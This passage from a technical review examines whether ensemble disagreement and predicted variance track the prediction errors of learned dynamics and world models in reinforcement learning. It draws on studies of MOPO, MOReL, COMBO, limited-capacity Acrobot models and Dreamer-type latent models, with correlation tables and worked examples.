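Lu and colleagues did measure actual errors, although they compared formulas for uncertainty and not ways of training the ensemble. They used recordings of two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper, made while the robots followed policies that ranged from random to expert. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

In the first test, they trained an ensemble on recordings of one policy and measured its errors on recordings of others. The second test reproduced what happens when an agent exploits its model. They trained policies inside the model without a penalty and picked the five whose rewards the model overestimated most. For every state and action that these policies produced in the model, they compared the model's predicted next state with the simulator's.

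The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the squared error of the prediction.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, other recordings | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between two means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Total standard deviation of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
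| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The second row is the cleanest test of disagreement. Its correlations are high for a quantity that doesn't use the true outcome, which is some of the best evidence that disagreement contains information about error. But for HalfCheetah the correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58 on the states that an exploitative policy visits, which are the states the penalty is meant for. Lu and colleagues call that result relatively poor.

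Predicted variance did nearly as well as disagreement. It is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, but these simulators have no randomness, so it must reflect the networks' own errors, as the regression loss allows. The total standard deviation, which includes both predicted variance and disagreement, had the highest rank correlation in every column, though by small margins.

The last two penalties also compare the members, but they depend heavily on the width of each predicted bell curve. Suppose two members' means differ by 0.05. If both predict a standard deviation of 0.1, a next state at one member's mean has a log-likelihood only 0.125 lower under the other member. If both predict 0.01, the difference is 12.5. The means disagree by the same amount, so a small error in the predicted width can affect the penalty more than the disagreement does.

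For the distance between means, the linear correlation with error was only 0.52 to 0.62. This penalty also grows with the number of ensemble members. For independent normal predictions with a standard deviation of 1, the largest gap between any two averages about 2.3 with five members and 3.1 with ten. An agent with a fixed threshold would therefore become more cautious if its ensemble grew from five networks to ten, even with the same data. The standard deviation doesn't have this problem, and in the tests it changed much less with the number of networks.

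Errors came in spikes rather than building up steadily as the model predicted further ahead, and the model often returned to accurate predictions afterwards. Lu and colleagues therefore also tested whether the penalties could serve as alarms for the largest errors. On the detection measure used in earlier tests, where guessing gives 0.5, the distance between means scored 0.90 for the worst 10% of errors and 0.93 for the worst 1%. But many of the alarms were false. The share of correct alarms, averaged over different thresholds, was 0.54 for the worst 10% of errors and 0.26 for the worst 1%.

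In these tests, the same penalty was worse at finding the 10% of states and actions furthest from the recorded data, with a detection score of 0.77, than at finding prediction errors. So a measure of missing knowledge cannot always both increase with distance from the data and track error, though one might want it to do both. A model that has learned how a leg moves may predict correctly for an unusual position of that leg, and low disagreement is appropriate there.

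### When predicted variance fails

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in *COMBO*, using tasks that take an agent further from its data. In one, the data come from a HalfCheetah learning to run, but the agent must learn to jump as high as possible. In the other, a four-legged robot that learned to run must now run at a 30-degree angle. They scaled the uncertainty estimate and the true error to between 0 and 1 and fitted a straight line to predict one from the other. On both tasks, the estimate predicted the error poorly.

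This is often relevant to offline methods, but it isn't evidence about disagreement, because the estimate tested was MOPO's penalty, the largest variance that any member predicts. Yu and colleagues suggest that bad uncertainty estimates may also explain the weaker results of MOReL, whose penalty is the distance between members' means, but they didn't test that penalty. They also don't report a correlation coefficient, and a straight line can fit badly even when a measure ranks errors fairly well.

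Their result makes sense given the problem Chua and colleagues had noticed. A network learns to predict variance from its errors on training data, so the predicted variance can be informative near those data but meaningless far from them, such as when a robot that has never jumped first does so. There is at least a reason to expect disagreement to rise there, because the training data don't force the ensemble members' predictions to agree.

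Offline methods still rely on the correlation between ensemble spread and prediction error. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) lists the standard deviation of ensemble predictions as a typical penalty and describes epistemic uncertainty as typically highly correlated with error outside the data. The HalfCheetah and Hopper results support this for states slightly outside the recorded data, but give less support for the states that a planner reaches by optimizing aggressively.

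### Networks too small for the dynamics

Disagreement has the opposite weakness to predicted variance. It can fail on inputs well covered by the training data if the networks can't fit that data. *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity* (Abbas, Sokota et al., 2020) studied this failure in detail.

Suppose the true function is $x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1, and each ensemble member can only fit a straight line. The best-fitting line is flat, at 1/3. With plenty of data, all members predict 1/3 everywhere and their disagreement is close to zero, although the prediction at $x=1$ is off by 2/3. As in the earlier regression example, a learned variance would equal the squared error, which is 4/9 at $x=1$ and 1/9 at $x=0$. At $x=3$ the error is 26/3, but no training data constrains the predicted variance there.

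Abbas and colleagues first tested this on the curve

$$y=x+\sin(4x)+\sin(13x),$$

with 5,000 noiseless examples between −1 and 2. Networks with three hidden layers of 64 units fitted the curve, and their disagreement was low within this range and high outside it. Networks with one hidden layer of 64 units couldn't follow all the wiggles. Their disagreement didn't show where they were wrong, but their predicted variance did. Prior functions, bootstrapping combined with prior functions, and dropout all missed the errors too.

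Networks with a single layer of 2,048 units also failed to fit the curve. A network of that size should be able to represent it closely, so the problem was probably the training rather than the size. Shared error of this kind may therefore affect even networks that should be large enough to avoid it.

The second test used Acrobot, a simulated two-link gymnast that swings on a bar. The agent learned how much reward to expect from each state, using targets computed by simulating several steps ahead with a dynamics model. The model could speed up learning when it had 64 or 128 hidden units, but its errors could ruin learning when it had only 4 or 16.

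To protect the agent, Abbas and colleagues gave less weight to targets that relied on uncertain predictions. The weight of the target from $h$ imagined steps was

$$w_h=\frac{e^{-\sigma^2_{1:h}/\tau}}{\sum_i e^{-\sigma^2_{1:i}/\tau}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{1:h}$ is the sum of the uncertainties over those steps and $\tau$ was 0.1. If the sums for one, two and three steps are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.3, the weights are 58%, 39% and 3%. If the members agree on the same wrong predictions, all the sums are near zero and each target gets a third of the weight, however wrong the longest one is.

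The agent learned well when it used predicted variance, even with four hidden units. When it used disagreement instead, it did about as well at first, but its performance consistently collapsed later in training, probably because the ensemble members had converged to similar wrong models.

A further experiment compared the uncertainty estimates directly with true errors, using 20 networks with four hidden units and averaging the results over 30 runs. During training, squared error became less correlated with disagreement and more correlated with predicted variance. The sum of disagreement and predicted variance correlated with error more strongly than either alone throughout training. This sum was also the best penalty for HalfCheetah and Hopper, where the networks were much larger.

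Abbas and colleagues attribute this shared error to "model inadequacy", which they distinguish from uncertainty about the weights. They expect disagreement to measure only the second.

The last experiment measured errors on transitions from the agent's own memory, which the networks had trained on. It therefore doesn't show that predicted variance would work on a jump the agent had never tried, and the *COMBO* result suggests it might not.

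### World models that learn from images

Newer agents often plan from camera images, using a world model that compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how that state will change. The model's errors are harder to interpret because a small difference between two latent states may not correspond to a small difference in the world.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of model used by Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state and measured their disagreement. They compared Dreamer-type models with an older kind of ensemble that works directly on a robot's positions and speeds, starting both from unfamiliar states. The older kind became unstable as it predicted further ahead, and its disagreement rose along with its error. The Dreamer-type models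 tended to drift back toward familiar latent states, and their disagreement then fell even though the predicted motion no longer matched what the robot would do.

Suppose a robot is about to fall, but the model predicts that it recovers its stride. From then on, every ensemble member is predicting ordinary running, which they all predict well. Their agreement at each of these steps is justified, because a running robot would move that way, so disagreement at these steps can't reveal the earlier mistake. This drift toward familiar states is especially harmful when those states carry high rewards, because the agent then learns to favor actions that lead to a fall.

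Berger and colleagues present their pictures of this drift as observations, not definitive findings. They also used the networks' disagreement to pick the familiar and unfamiliar starting states, so the experiment couldn't find unfamiliar states on which the networks agreed from the start.

Over shorter periods, disagreement tracks error in some conditions but not others. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) used a simulated cheetah to test five predictors that shared one fixed image-processing network. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027, indistinguishable from zero, when they were random. A follow-up varied the starting situation and the actions separately, and the correlation declined as either became less familiar.

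The correlation also depended on the type of model, and was 0.776 and 0.417 for two other architectures. For both, disagreement ranked errors better than distance from the training data did, and adding distance to disagreement made the ranking slightly worse. Adding distance had helped a little for the original five predictors, so a correction that works for one model may not work for another.

The error for the five predictors was a difference between lists of features, which may leave out what matters. In another experiment, Vakalis examined how three models predicted the effect of an action. Their predicted changes in the features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, but the part that encoded the cheetah's speed was almost at right angles to the true change and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. Disagreement could rank the overall error well and still miss this kind of mistake.

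Khan and Šiljak, in *Nothing to Disagree About*, therefore measured error in physical units. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, and they trained a separate network to read the block's position from the latent state. The correlation of 0.56 from the first section is for predictions one step ahead. When the model predicted further ahead, as a planner does, the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step. Disagreement kept growing over 50 steps, so these models didn't show the drift toward agreement seen in Dreamer, but it grew for both good and bad predictions. Across a whole imagined sequence, counting the steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did.

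They then changed the environment in the middle of a run. When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing the lighting, which doesn't affect how the block moves, raised disagreement to 1.13 times its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of runs with the slippery floor.

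The models received three frames at a time, and a simple classifier could often determine from the same frames whether the floor was slippery, so the models could in principle have detected the change. To test what information they used, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, which removed all motion. Errors changed by less than 3%, even on the slippery floor, whereas frames from a different scene raised errors by 6% to 65%. The models therefore used the content of the frames but did not rely on the block's motion.

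Doing otherwise would barely have improved their predictions on the training data. All the data had the same friction, and the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the current frame and the action were nearly enough to predict the next frame. Resampling these data would still train every member on the same friction.

Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't help, because the members can't disagree about something they don't represent. This is convincing for new seeds and bootstrapping, but less so for prior functions. A fixed random function of all three frames would respond to the block's motion even if training had not used it, so members could disagree about a block that slides without being pushed. They suggest testing random priors in future work. Their ensemble also had only three members, trained for about 5% as many steps as the published model, so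 better-trained members might disagree by different amounts. But the published model also ignored the block's motion, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the main result.

One signal, the difference between the predicted and observed frames, did respond to the slippery floor, rising to 2.08 times its normal level. A robot could use it to detect that something had changed and slow down, but the signal is available only after the robot takes a step, so it can't help a planner choose between actions beforehand.
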